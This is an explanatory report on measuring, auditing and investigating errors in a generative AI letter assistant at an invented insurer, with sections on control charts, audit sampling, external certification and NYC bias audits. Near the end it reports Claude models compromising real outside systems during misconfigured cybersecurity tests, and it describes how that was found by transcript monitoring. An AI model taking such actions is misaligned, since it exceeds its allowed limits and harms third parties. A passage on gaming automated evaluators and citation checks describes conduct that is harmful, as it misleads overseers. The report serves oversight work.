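| Time per review | Median time from opening to decision | 3 minutes | Drafts left open on an unattended screen |
| Log coverage | Letters with a complete trace ÷ letters posted | 96.4% | Gaps that all affect one type of letter |
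| Time to detect | Median days from posting to discovery | 10 days | Errors that nobody has discovered |
| Overdue actions | Repairs past their deadline | 0 | Deadlines that managers have moved |

An override rate of 1% means that handlers approve 99% of drafts unchanged. The assistant could be getting 1% of letters wrong while handlers catch every error, or it could equally be getting 5% wrong while handlers catch a fifth of the errors. At the insurer's 2% error rate, perfect reviewers would approve 98% of drafts and reviewers who read nothing would approve 100%, a difference of only two percentage points. The approval rate is therefore informative only alongside the seeded-error catch rate.

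Edit rates also don't show whether an edit matters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly measure AI drafts by message length and edit distance, which is the amount of text that people change. Deleting the word "not" from a refusal reverses the decision, but it can count as a smaller edit than a new greeting. The insurer could have handlers mark each edit as a correction or a preference, and count only the corrections.

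In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of notes unedited. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time. A rise in the share of heavily edited notes may mean that the drafts have become worse, and a rise in the share of unedited notes may mean that physicians have stopped checking.

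Average review times can hide rushed reviews. If half the handlers approved each letter in 10 seconds and the other half took almost six minutes, the mean would be three minutes. The share of refusals approved in under 30 seconds would be a better warning sign, since nobody can open the policy and check a clause that fast.

Time to detect overstates performance more than the other indicators do because it covers only the errors that somebody found. If 120 wrong letters go out and one recipient in twenty complains, the figure covers six letters and omits the other 114, including any like the burst pipe letter. The dashboard should show how many errors the figure covers alongside the total number estimated from the random sample.

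### What usage logs can show

Audit logs can supply some indicators with little effort. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the logs of an electronic health record system to study 75 healthcare staff in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital system improved its prompts.

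Staff replied faster when they started from a draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the university's account of the same study, gives a median reply time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, over more than 55,000 messages. This is the 7% saving the study reports. But the system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, and reading or ignoring those drafts also took time.

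A dashboard that showed only the 7% would therefore exaggerate the benefit. The usage rate also depends on its denominator. If four out of five messages get no reply, the rate is one-fifth as large when calculated as a share of all drafts rather than as a share of replies. The logs could show that someone used a draft, but not whether the draft was correct or whether the person had read it properly.

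Comparing people who use AI with people who do not can also mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, found that clinicians spent an average of 22 fewer seconds editing each AI-assisted note. When the researchers compared the AI-assisted and ordinary notes of the same 164 clinicians, they found no significant difference. At the insurer, experienced handlers who work quickly might also be the ones who like the assistant. Comparing each handler's times with their own earlier times would remove most of this effect.

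### Working out when an alarm should go off

Error counts vary by chance from month to month. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, separates this variation from a real change. The usual rule is to investigate when a value falls more than three standard deviations from its normal level (Benneyan, 2001, *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*).

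With 300 letters a month and a normal error rate of 2%, the insurer expects six errors. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.42, so the limit is 6 + 3 × 2.42 = 13.3, and the alarm goes off at 14 errors. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs in about one month in 300.

The same rule is slow to detect a real increase in errors. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the expected count is 12, still below the limit. The chance of reaching 14 and triggering the alarm in a given month is only 32%. The chance of three months in a row without an alarm is also 32%. At a 40% catch rate, about 120 extra wrong letters go out to customers in each of those months.

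A larger sample helps but takes longer to read. A cumulative chart makes better use of the same sample by adding up small excesses over time. The insurer could start a running total at zero, then each month add the number of errors, subtract nine, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. Nine is halfway between the six errors expected at 2% and the 12 expected at 4%. The insurer would raise an alarm when the total reached six. Suppose the counts in four successive months are 8, 11, 10 and 12. The running total is then 0, 2, 3 and 6, which triggers the alarm in the fourth month even though no month's count reached 14.

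| Rule | False alarms at 2% | Average wait at 3% | Average wait at 4% | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 letters, alarm at 14 errors | 1 in about 300 months | 14 months | 3.2 months | 50 hours a month |
| 300 letters, running total | 1 in about 440 months | 9 months | 2.6 months | 50 hours a month |
| 1,000 letters, alarm at 34 errors | 1 in about 400 months | 4 months | 1.2 months | 167 hours a month |

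The running total helps more with a rise to 3% than with a rise to 4%. This fits the guidance in SAS's statistical software documentation, *XCHART Statement*, that cumulative charts, which plot such totals, work best for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The rise to 3% is a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, and the rise to 4% is 2.5. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a cumulative chart detected a lasting change in escalator faults and repairs within 16 observations, while a chart that evaluated each point separately missed it.

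For very rare errors, Benneyan recommends counting the cases between one error and the next. Suppose the refund agent normally pays a wrong amount once in 1,000 refunds. Monthly counts would mostly be between zero and four and would reveal little. But if three errors in a row each came within 210 refunds of the previous one, the insurer should investigate, because at the normal error rate this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

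These limits all depend on the normal rate, and one month's sample is too small to estimate it well. If the true rate were 3% when the insurer set the norm at 2%, the first rule would raise an alarm in about 7% of months even if the error rate had not changed. Six months of samples, with 36 errors in 1,800 letters, would narrow the range for the true rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

A normal error rate may also be unacceptable. Benneyan gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where half of all medications cause harm, month after month, and the chart never raises an alarm because the rate is steady. The insurer's managers therefore need to set a second limit, the highest error rate they are willing to accept, based on how errors affect customers rather than on statistics.

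### Giving each threshold an owner

To make sure that every alarm gets a response, the insurer could assign its thresholds like this:

| Trigger (invented) | Owner | Deadline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 errors in a month's sample, or a running total of 6 | Head of claims | Two working days | Suspend a template or the whole assistant |
| One draft based on an out-of-date policy | Engineer on duty | One hour | Hold all drafts for that type of policy |
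| Seeded-error catch rate below 30% | Claims quality manager | Five working days | Require a second reader for refusals |
| Less than 99% of refunds fully logged | Operations manager | Same day | Pause the refund agent |

The second trigger needs no sampling, because software can compare policy dates on every draft. The insurer should add a similar trigger whenever it finds another fault that software can detect.

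If the owner does not act by the deadline, the alarm should pass to a named superior or trigger the pause automatically. Carrying on can be sensible, but someone should have to sign that decision. The insurer should also log every alarm, the owner's decision and the reason as a decision record.

Managers will hesitate to pause the assistant if they can only switch it off entirely. Writing a letter takes about ten minutes and checking a draft takes three, so switching off the assistant would add about 53 hours of work a day, enough to occupy nearly seven full-time handlers. Suspending it for one type of policy would add far less work, so a manager is much more likely to do it on suspicion alone.

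Maiorano describes a test system for new software versions with three possible outcomes. A version that meets every target goes ahead. If it narrowly misses one, people investigate. If any score falls below 70% of its target, the system rejects the version. Over 38 test runs, it rejected two, both because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. The intermediate outcome is worth copying because it gives staff an option between ignoring an alarm and stopping everything. The system screened versions before release, so the results do not show how well such thresholds work once customers are involved.

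### Averages that hide a bad group

Suppose 400 of the insurer's letters go to customers who wrote in a language other than English, and 48 of those letters (12%) are wrong. If 152 of the other 9,600 are wrong (1.6%), the overall rate is still 2%. The monthly sample would include about 12 letters from the smaller group, with one or two errors among them, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

The insurer can sample such groups more heavily or combine several months of results. It has to choose the groups in advance, for example by language, type of policy, size of claim and version of the template, because searching through hundreds of groups afterwards will almost always turn up one that looks bad by chance.

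### Too many alarms

Dividing the results into groups increases the number of false alarms. Eight indicators for 20 groups make 160 charts. If each chart has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm at each check, the insurer can expect about one false alarm every two months with monthly checks, and about ten a month with checks every working day. Staff who investigate ten false alarms a month may assume that a real one is false too.

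Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but delays or loses some real ones. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for checking whether medical risk models work equally well for different groups of patients, measured this trade-off on a cumulative chart in 48 simulated runs, each with a planted change. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while the number of changes detected fell only from 41 to 38. The average delay before detection roughly doubled.

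That looks like a good trade-off, but its value depends on how much harm a delay would cause. The insurer might accept more false alarms for the refund agent, which can pay out money all day, than for letters. The insurer can also limit the main dashboard to charts that have an owner and an action attached.

### When staff work to the target

An indicator usually becomes less reliable once somebody's bonus depends on it. Handlers with a target for overrides can meet it by rejecting good drafts, and a manager with a target for overdue actions can meet it by extending the deadlines. Both improve the dashboard figures without protecting customers.

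Engineers can also improve an automated score without improving the output, sometimes unintentionally. If they keep adjusting the assistant's prompt until the evaluator flags fewer letters, they may only have found wording that the evaluator doesn't flag. Maiorano acknowledges that the citation test can be gamed. It checks for signs of a source in the answer, so an assistant could pass by citing a document that does not support its claim.

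The random sample is harder to manipulate, as long as software picks the letters after handlers have finished with them and people outside the claims department check them. The insurer should avoid tying pay to any single indicator. It should also show side by side figures that are hard to improve together by cheating, such as the seeded-error catch rate and the number of good letters that handlers reject.

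### The lack of direct evidence

There is very little direct evidence that risk dashboards for generative AI reduce harm. None of the studies discussed here compared similar organisations with and without a dashboard, or counted the people harmed before and after an organisation introduced one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance in medical AI, recommends cumulative charts for catching gradual changes, but catching a change is only the second of the five steps that a correction requires.

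The evidence for dashboards is therefore indirect. Control charts have a long record in manufacturing, and the arithmetic shows that people who look at individual letters will not notice when the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. However, a dashboard takes staff time that could go into checking letters or fixing known faults, and green numbers may reassure managers without good reason.

A deployer could test its own dashboard by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its claims teams and comparing the share of letters that each half gets wrong. With 1.2% of posted letters wrong, it would need to check about 3,900 letters from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a cut to 0.6%, which would take 1,300 hours of reading in total. Detecting a cut to 0.9% would take about 18,000 letters from each half and 6,000 hours in total. Few organisations would pay for that on their own, but several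 insurers with similar assistants could share the work.

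## Carrying out internal and external audits

The managers responsible for a dashboard also supply most of its figures, so people outside their team need to check the figures and the controls behind them. Internal auditors can examine both, but most external auditors do not examine the deployer's own output.

### Scope and criteria

The fictional insurer's internal auditors already check a sample of 50 letters for errors each quarter. In the yearly audit of the letter assistant, they test the controls instead.

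The auditors begin by writing down the scope, which covers the assistant, its document store, the handlers' review and the dashboard alarms from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The insurer posted 120,000 letters in that time. The auditors need to copy their sample in October, because the insurer deletes prompts and drafts after 13 months and the oldest will be deleted in November. Claims managers can comment on the scope but should not set it. If they left out the document store, the audit would miss the cause of the wrong refusal to the customer with the burst pipe.

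The next step is to set the criteria, which are the statements that the auditors will test. Each criterion should be specific, such as "Before releasing a refusal, the handler compares it with the policy in force on the date of the loss", because auditors can't test a vague one like "Handlers review letters carefully". The insurer can take criteria from its own procedures, from any law that applies, such as the AI Act for high-risk systems, and from published guidance.

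The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that writes security standards, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) for organisations that use AI services and are responsible for their own controls over them. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that the organisation has an independent assessment at least once a year, that it does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and that the people who manage the AI systems do not control the assessment. Auditors should also ask for real examples of prompt templates, configuration scripts and change tickets.

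The guidance comes from security specialists, so an insurer needs to add its own criteria. For instance, the steps on checking output cover insecure or adversarial behaviour. An auditor who followed them literally could miss a polite refusal that cites last year's policy.

### Testing the design before the operation

A control can fail because it would not work even if everyone followed it, or because people do not follow it. Auditors call the first a design failure and the second an operating failure, and they need different evidence for each.

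| Control (invented) | Question about its design | Evidence that it operated |
|---|---|---|
| Handler approves each refusal | Does the review screen show the policy in force on the date of the loss? | Release records for a sample of refusals |
| Managers approve each template | Does the approval lapse when the provider changes the model? | Every template change in the year, matched with its approval |
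| Seeded-error test | Do the seeded letters include the mistakes found since the last test? | The results of every test in the year |
| Alarm at 14 errors in a month | Can the head of claims suspend a template without asking anyone? | Every alarm in the year, with the response and its time |

An auditor tests the design by sitting beside a handler and following one letter from request to release, asking what the handler opens and what she would do if something looked wrong. At the insurer, the auditor sees that the screen shows the policy wording the assistant retrieved, whether or not it is the right one, so a handler can follow the procedure, check every clause against that screen and still release the incorrect burst pipe letter.

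For this reason the auditors should look at the design first. If they began with 60 release records and found that all 60 handlers had checked the clause, they could report that the control worked in every case.

Controls that run as ordinary software need fewer tests of operation. If a rule holds back letters that rely on an out-of-date policy, auditors can test it with one old version of the policy wording, one current version and one undated version, then repeat the test whenever engineers change the code. They also need to confirm that the rule was switched on all year. An automated evaluator built on a language model needs more than a few test cases, because it will catch some wrong letters and miss others of the same type.

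### Following letters from request to release

For each letter in the sample, the auditors take these steps:

1. Find the letter in the posting system's list and use its trace number to open the trace log and the release record.
2. Calculate the fingerprint of the posted text and compare it with the one in the release record.
3. Compare the template and the dated model version in the trace with the approval in force that day.
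4. Look up the customer's policy in the policy system and compare its edition with the one the assistant retrieved.
5. Decide from the claim file and the policy whether the letter is correct.
6. Read the handler's reason, and note which edition she checked and how long she had the draft open.

The auditor decides whether the letter is correct before reading the handler's reason, so that a confident explanation does not sway the decision.

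The burst pipe letter passes the first two steps but fails step 3, because the template's approval did not cover the model version of 14 September. Every refusal on a home policy since that date fails for the same reason, so the auditors can report the problem without finding more examples. The letter also fails steps 4 and 5 because its wording is outdated.

Auditors have to draw the sample from the posting system because letters without a trace don't appear in the trace log. In the hypothetical month with 10,000 posted letters and 9,640 complete traces, a random sample of 60 posted letters would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the 360 without a complete trace (1 − 0.964⁶⁰). Comparing the posting records with the trace log by computer would find all 360.

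The auditors can then look for what the letters missing from the log have in common. Suppose 310 of them answer claims that came with many photographs, because the logging software drops very large spans. If there were 1,000 such claims, the log covers only 69% of them, compared with 99.4% of ordinary claims. For letters with no trace at all, the auditors should ask the handlers how they wrote them. The handlers may have typed the letters themselves or used a chatbot on a personal account.

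### How little a clean sample proves

Auditors of financial controls often test 25 to 60 cases of a control that operates many times a day. A sample of that size can contain no failures even when the control sometimes fails.

If the control fails in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random cases include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

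*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 25 cases this gives 11.3%, and for 60 cases 4.9%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of cases.

| Letters tested | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If auditors check 25 letters and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that handlers skipped the policy check on no more than about 1,100 of the month's 10,000 letters. If they check 60 and find none, the limit falls to about 490. Both limits assume that the auditors chose the letters at random and set the sample size in advance. An auditor who finds a failure in 25 letters and keeps adding letters until the rate looks acceptable can't claim 95% confidence in the result.

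A control can fail without producing a wrong letter. If handlers skip the check on 10% of letters, a sample of 60 should contain about six unchecked letters. Most of those will be correct because the assistant gets 98% of its drafts right. Auditors who looked only for letters that were both unchecked and wrong would have an 11% chance of finding at least one in the sample.

Some controls run too rarely to sample. The head of claims reviews the dashboard once a month, so the auditors can read all twelve records from the year.

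The auditors can test every logged letter, instead of a sample, for anything a program can check. A query on policy editions would find all 100 letters with errors from the outdated file, whereas a random sample of 60 from the year's 120,000 letters would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The auditors can then spend their reading time on questions that need judgment.

### Findings and follow-up

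A useful finding contains enough for a manager to act on. The insurer's auditors might write this one:

- *Criterion:* handlers compare each refusal with the policy in force on the date of the loss.
- *Condition:* in September, 100 letters relied on the 2025 wording although the customers had 2026 policies.
- *Cause:* nobody is responsible for removing old wordings from the document store, and the review screen shows the wording that the assistant retrieved.
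- *Effect:* if each customer lost as much as the one with the burst pipe, the total is £140,000.
- *Action:* the head of claims names an owner for the document store within a week, and engineers connect the review screen to the policy system within six weeks.

Because this report identifies the cause as well as the condition, managers can see that an email asking handlers to take more care would not help. A report that described only the condition would probably have led to such an email.

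The auditors should tell the head of claims about the 100 letters without waiting for the final report, since some customers may be paying for repairs that the insurer owes them.

Auditors should follow up by testing the repair, because a closed ticket doesn't prove that it works. Six weeks later, they can put an old wording into a test copy of the document store, request a letter and see which policy appears on the review screen. If managers decide not to make a repair, the Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to check for a formal process for accepting the risk. At the insurer, this would be a risk waiver. The auditors should count overdue repairs from the original deadline, even if managers have since moved it.

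### What external auditors examine

Suppliers and deployers often cite certificates and audit reports as evidence that an AI system is safe to use. Whether such a document is relevant to the insurer's letters depends on what its author examined.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has these and follows them, normally returns every year, and renews the certificate after three years. The insurer could hold a valid certificate while 2% of its drafts were wrong, provided it had assessed that risk and was managing it. A certificate can also cover only part of an organisation, so a reader should check that its scope includes the claims department.

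ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. It helps a deployer choose a certifier but does not involve examining the deployer's AI.

For a service-organisation report, such as the American SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, and the supplier gives the report to its customers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The insurer might learn from such a report that its model provider protects the insurer's prompts, but it could not learn whether its own document store contains an old policy. The report may also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, and the insurer's auditors should check that its staff operate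 them.

Technical testers examine how a system behaves. If they test the model alone, they learn nothing about the insurer's documents, templates or handlers. To find the burst pipe error, they would have to test the whole assistant with the real document store.

The insurer can also choose criteria and hire a firm to test against them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes such a "criterion audit", in which the auditor turns a requirement into specific statements and checks the evidence for each. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools. The law requires statistics, but the framework treats governance and a risk assessment as prerequisites for producing them properly. People who carry out such audits wrote the framework, and they have a commercial interest in wider ones. Still, statistics alone would not reveal a cause such as an old policy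 in a document store.

| External examination | What the auditor examines | Does the auditor read the insurer's letters? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification of the insurer | Policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews | Perhaps a few, to see whether staff follow the procedure |
| Assessment of a certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier's staff and methods | No |
| Service-organisation report on the model provider | The provider's own controls | No |
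| Legally required bias audit of a hiring tool | Results for applicants of each sex and race | No |
| Technical test of the model | Its answers to test questions | No |
| Technical test of the whole assistant | Letters drafted from test claims | Only if the contract includes real letters |
| Audit against the insurer's own criteria | Whatever the criteria cover | Yes, if a criterion concerns them |

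### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers that use these tools must have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law could apply to a language model that scores job applicants, although it is not specifically about generative AI.

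The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The federal agencies that enforce US employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

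For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (5%) and notices from only 13 (3%).

Those figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers also decide whether the law covers their tool. One test is whether the tool's score counts for more than any other factor, so two employers with the same software can reach different answers, and outsiders cannot check either answer. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

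Employers also have an incentive not to publish audits, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Nearly all the published reports showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers and auditors had overwritten old reports by posting the new year's report at the same web address. The researchers knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city.

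Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose 20 more people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and none advances. If all 20 are women, the women's selection rate falls from 40% to 33% and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. The researchers found that most audits did not report ratios suggesting a problem, but when they allowed for missing data, many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8.

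In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

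The gap between one and 17 raises concerns about auditors as well as employers, because auditors miss things just as reviewers do. The insurer could have a second auditor repeat ten of the 60 letter checks without seeing the first auditor's results. It can avoid the other weaknesses of the New York system more cheaply by keeping every old report and letting internal audit, rather than the claims department, decide which systems to examine.

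### Independence, access and the right to publish

An outside auditor's report is of little use if the organisation chose the evidence or can suppress the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules left it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The most detailed recent terms for evaluators come from two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their evaluators study new models and safety measures rather than office letters, but a deployer that hires an auditor has to settle the same questions.

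In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of the arrangements, using EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

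| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
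| Other terms on publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Information from talks with employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics say OpenAI offered less than it had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

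Even when auditors have wide access, readers may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and indicate what important evidence it could not discuss. These disclosures let readers know how much they are taking on trust.

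Paying for external audits is a further difficulty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not disqualify an audit. The greater danger is that a client may be able to replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.

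The insurer's situation is easier in one respect, because most of what it needs to hide is customers' personal data, and an auditor can remove names from a report without hiding the error rate. Its contract could let the auditor choose the letters, read the posting list and trace logs directly, and interview handlers without a manager present. It could also borrow two terms from the Transluce agreement: the evaluator reports which requests for access the company declined, and a committee of the board receives the unredacted findings. The board, rather than the head of claims, should decide whether to rehire the auditor.

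### When the system changes between audits

A yearly audit describes a system that may no longer exist when the report comes out. The insurer's provider released one model version on 2 July and another on 14 September. At that pace, it would release about five versions a year, and a sample of 60 letters would include only about 12 from each. Even if none of the 12 letters from the newest version shows a failure, that version's failure rate could be as high as 22%.

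The objection is strong for audit findings about how often the assistant makes mistakes, but weaker for controls that do not depend on the model. For example, if nobody owned the document store in January, a new model in July would not have changed that.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends auditing after each important change, in addition to the yearly assessment. It also suggests asking the teams concerned how they keep their assurance current when a provider updates its model. The insurer might choose four triggers: a new model version, a new source of documents, a new refusal template and any new power to act. The auditors would retest only the controls the change affects. If each retest took 20 hours, five new model versions a year would take 100 hours.

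Engineers who want to avoid an audit may describe a large change as a small one, so auditors should get the list of changes directly from the log and decide for themselves which ones matter.

With continuous auditing, the auditors' own program could match posted letters with traces, compare policy editions and look for model versions without an approval every night. It would have reported the unapproved version on the night of 14 September, a week before the burst pipe letter. It would also have found the wrong policy edition in that letter within hours of posting, soon enough for the insurer to correct the refusal before the customer had to pay the £1,400 herself.

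This speed puts the auditors' independence at risk. If the nightly program works well, claims managers may stop running their own checks and wait for the auditors to call. The auditors are then operating a control, and nobody independent is left to test it. Evaluators who work inside AI companies face similar pressure. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be valuable, but someone who helps repair a system is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

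The insurer can reduce this risk by handing any useful nightly test to the claims department, which would run it as an ordinary control with its own owner and deadline. The auditors would then go back to testing whether the control works, for example by planting an old policy edition and timing the response. An auditor who wrote the test should not audit it. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The insurer could similarly require an engineer who moves from the assistant's team to internal audit to wait a year before auditing the assistant.

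## Using the records after an incident

Audits follow a schedule, but a deployer can learn of a serious error on any day, often from a customer. It then has to work out from its records what happened and who else the error affected. An investigation has eight steps:

1. *Stop the harm.* Suspend the part of the system that produces the error.
2. *Preserve the records.* Pause deletion and copy anything that somebody could overwrite.
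3. *Establish the sequence.* Put the events in order, using records from more than one system.
4. *Find other affected cases.* Search for every output that could have the same fault.
5. *Separate cause from coincidence.* Test whether the suspected change really produces the error.
6. *Correct.* Repair the outcome for each person affected.
7. *Notify.* Tell those people, and any authority that needs to know.
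8. *Change the control.* Fix the weakness that let the error through, and test the repair.

The steps can overlap. In particular, a deployer can correct letters and tell customers before it is sure of the cause.

### A wrong appeals deadline

The invented insurer gives customers 30 days to send missing documents and 90 days to appeal against a refusal. Version 18 of its refusal template explains the two deadlines separately. On Monday 2 November 2026 the insurer switches to version 19, which is shorter and puts both deadlines in one sentence. The model now sometimes writes 30 days for both. On 12 November a customer phones to ask why her letter gives her 30 days to appeal when her policy booklet gives 90.

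The head of claims suspends version 19 that morning and holds any refusals that are waiting to go out. Other letters continue as usual. Before the insurer can go back to version 18, somebody has to test it with the new model the provider released on 5 November. Until then, handlers write the refusals themselves. The insurer sends about 70 a day, and writing one takes seven minutes longer than checking a draft, so this adds about eight hours of work a day.

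The records team then pauses deletion of everything connected with refusals since late October. Engineers must leave version 19 as it is and save any repair as version 20, because editing the faulty template would destroy the best evidence. The team also asks the model provider to keep its logs, which the provider might otherwise delete sooner than the insurer would. Cancelling an agent's passwords and access tokens stops it and preserves its working files, which deleting the machine it runs on would destroy.

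Next, an investigator builds a timeline:

| Time (invented) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 15:10 | Head of claims approves version 19 after 200 test letters | Decision record |
| 2 November, 09:00 | Version 19 goes live | Software release log |
| 2 November, 09:42 | Assistant drafts the first letter with a 30-day appeal period | Trace log |
| 2 November, 11:05 | That letter goes out | Posting system |
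| 5 November, 06:00 | The new model version answers for the first time | Trace log |
| 12 November, 09:20 | Customer phones | Call record |
| 12 November, 10:05 | Head of claims suspends version 19 | Decision record |

These records come from five systems, so the investigator should check that their clocks agree. If the posting system's clock were two hours slow, the first wrong letter would seem to have gone out before the assistant drafted it.

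The approval record leads to the test report, which shows why nobody noticed the fault before launch. The automated evaluator checked each test letter against the question "Does the letter give the appeals deadline?" Every letter gave a deadline, but the evaluator did not check whether it was correct.

### Finding the other letters

The log stores the template version with each model call, and the trace number connects the call to the posted letter. One query therefore finds every logged letter that used version 19:

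```sql
SELECT DISTINCT r.letter_id, r.customer_id, r.posted_at
FROM model_calls m
JOIN releases r ON r.trace_number = m.trace_number
WHERE m.template = 'refusal letter'
  AND m.template_version = 19;
```

The query returns 612 letters. Reading the appeals paragraph in each takes a minute, or about ten hours in total, and 145 have the wrong deadline. Searching the text for "30 days" would be faster, but it would miss letters that say "one month" and flag correct letters that use "30 days" for the documents deadline.

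The query cannot find letters that have no trace. The posting system lists another 23 refusals since 2 November, and handlers find the wrong deadline in five of them. One phone call has now led to the discovery of 150 wrong letters. The monthly random sample of 300 would have included only four or five of these, probably too few to reach the 14 errors that set off the alarm.

Anthropic also missed an incident when it first searched for cases of Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to help scan about 141,000 transcripts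 and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

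### Separating cause from coincidence

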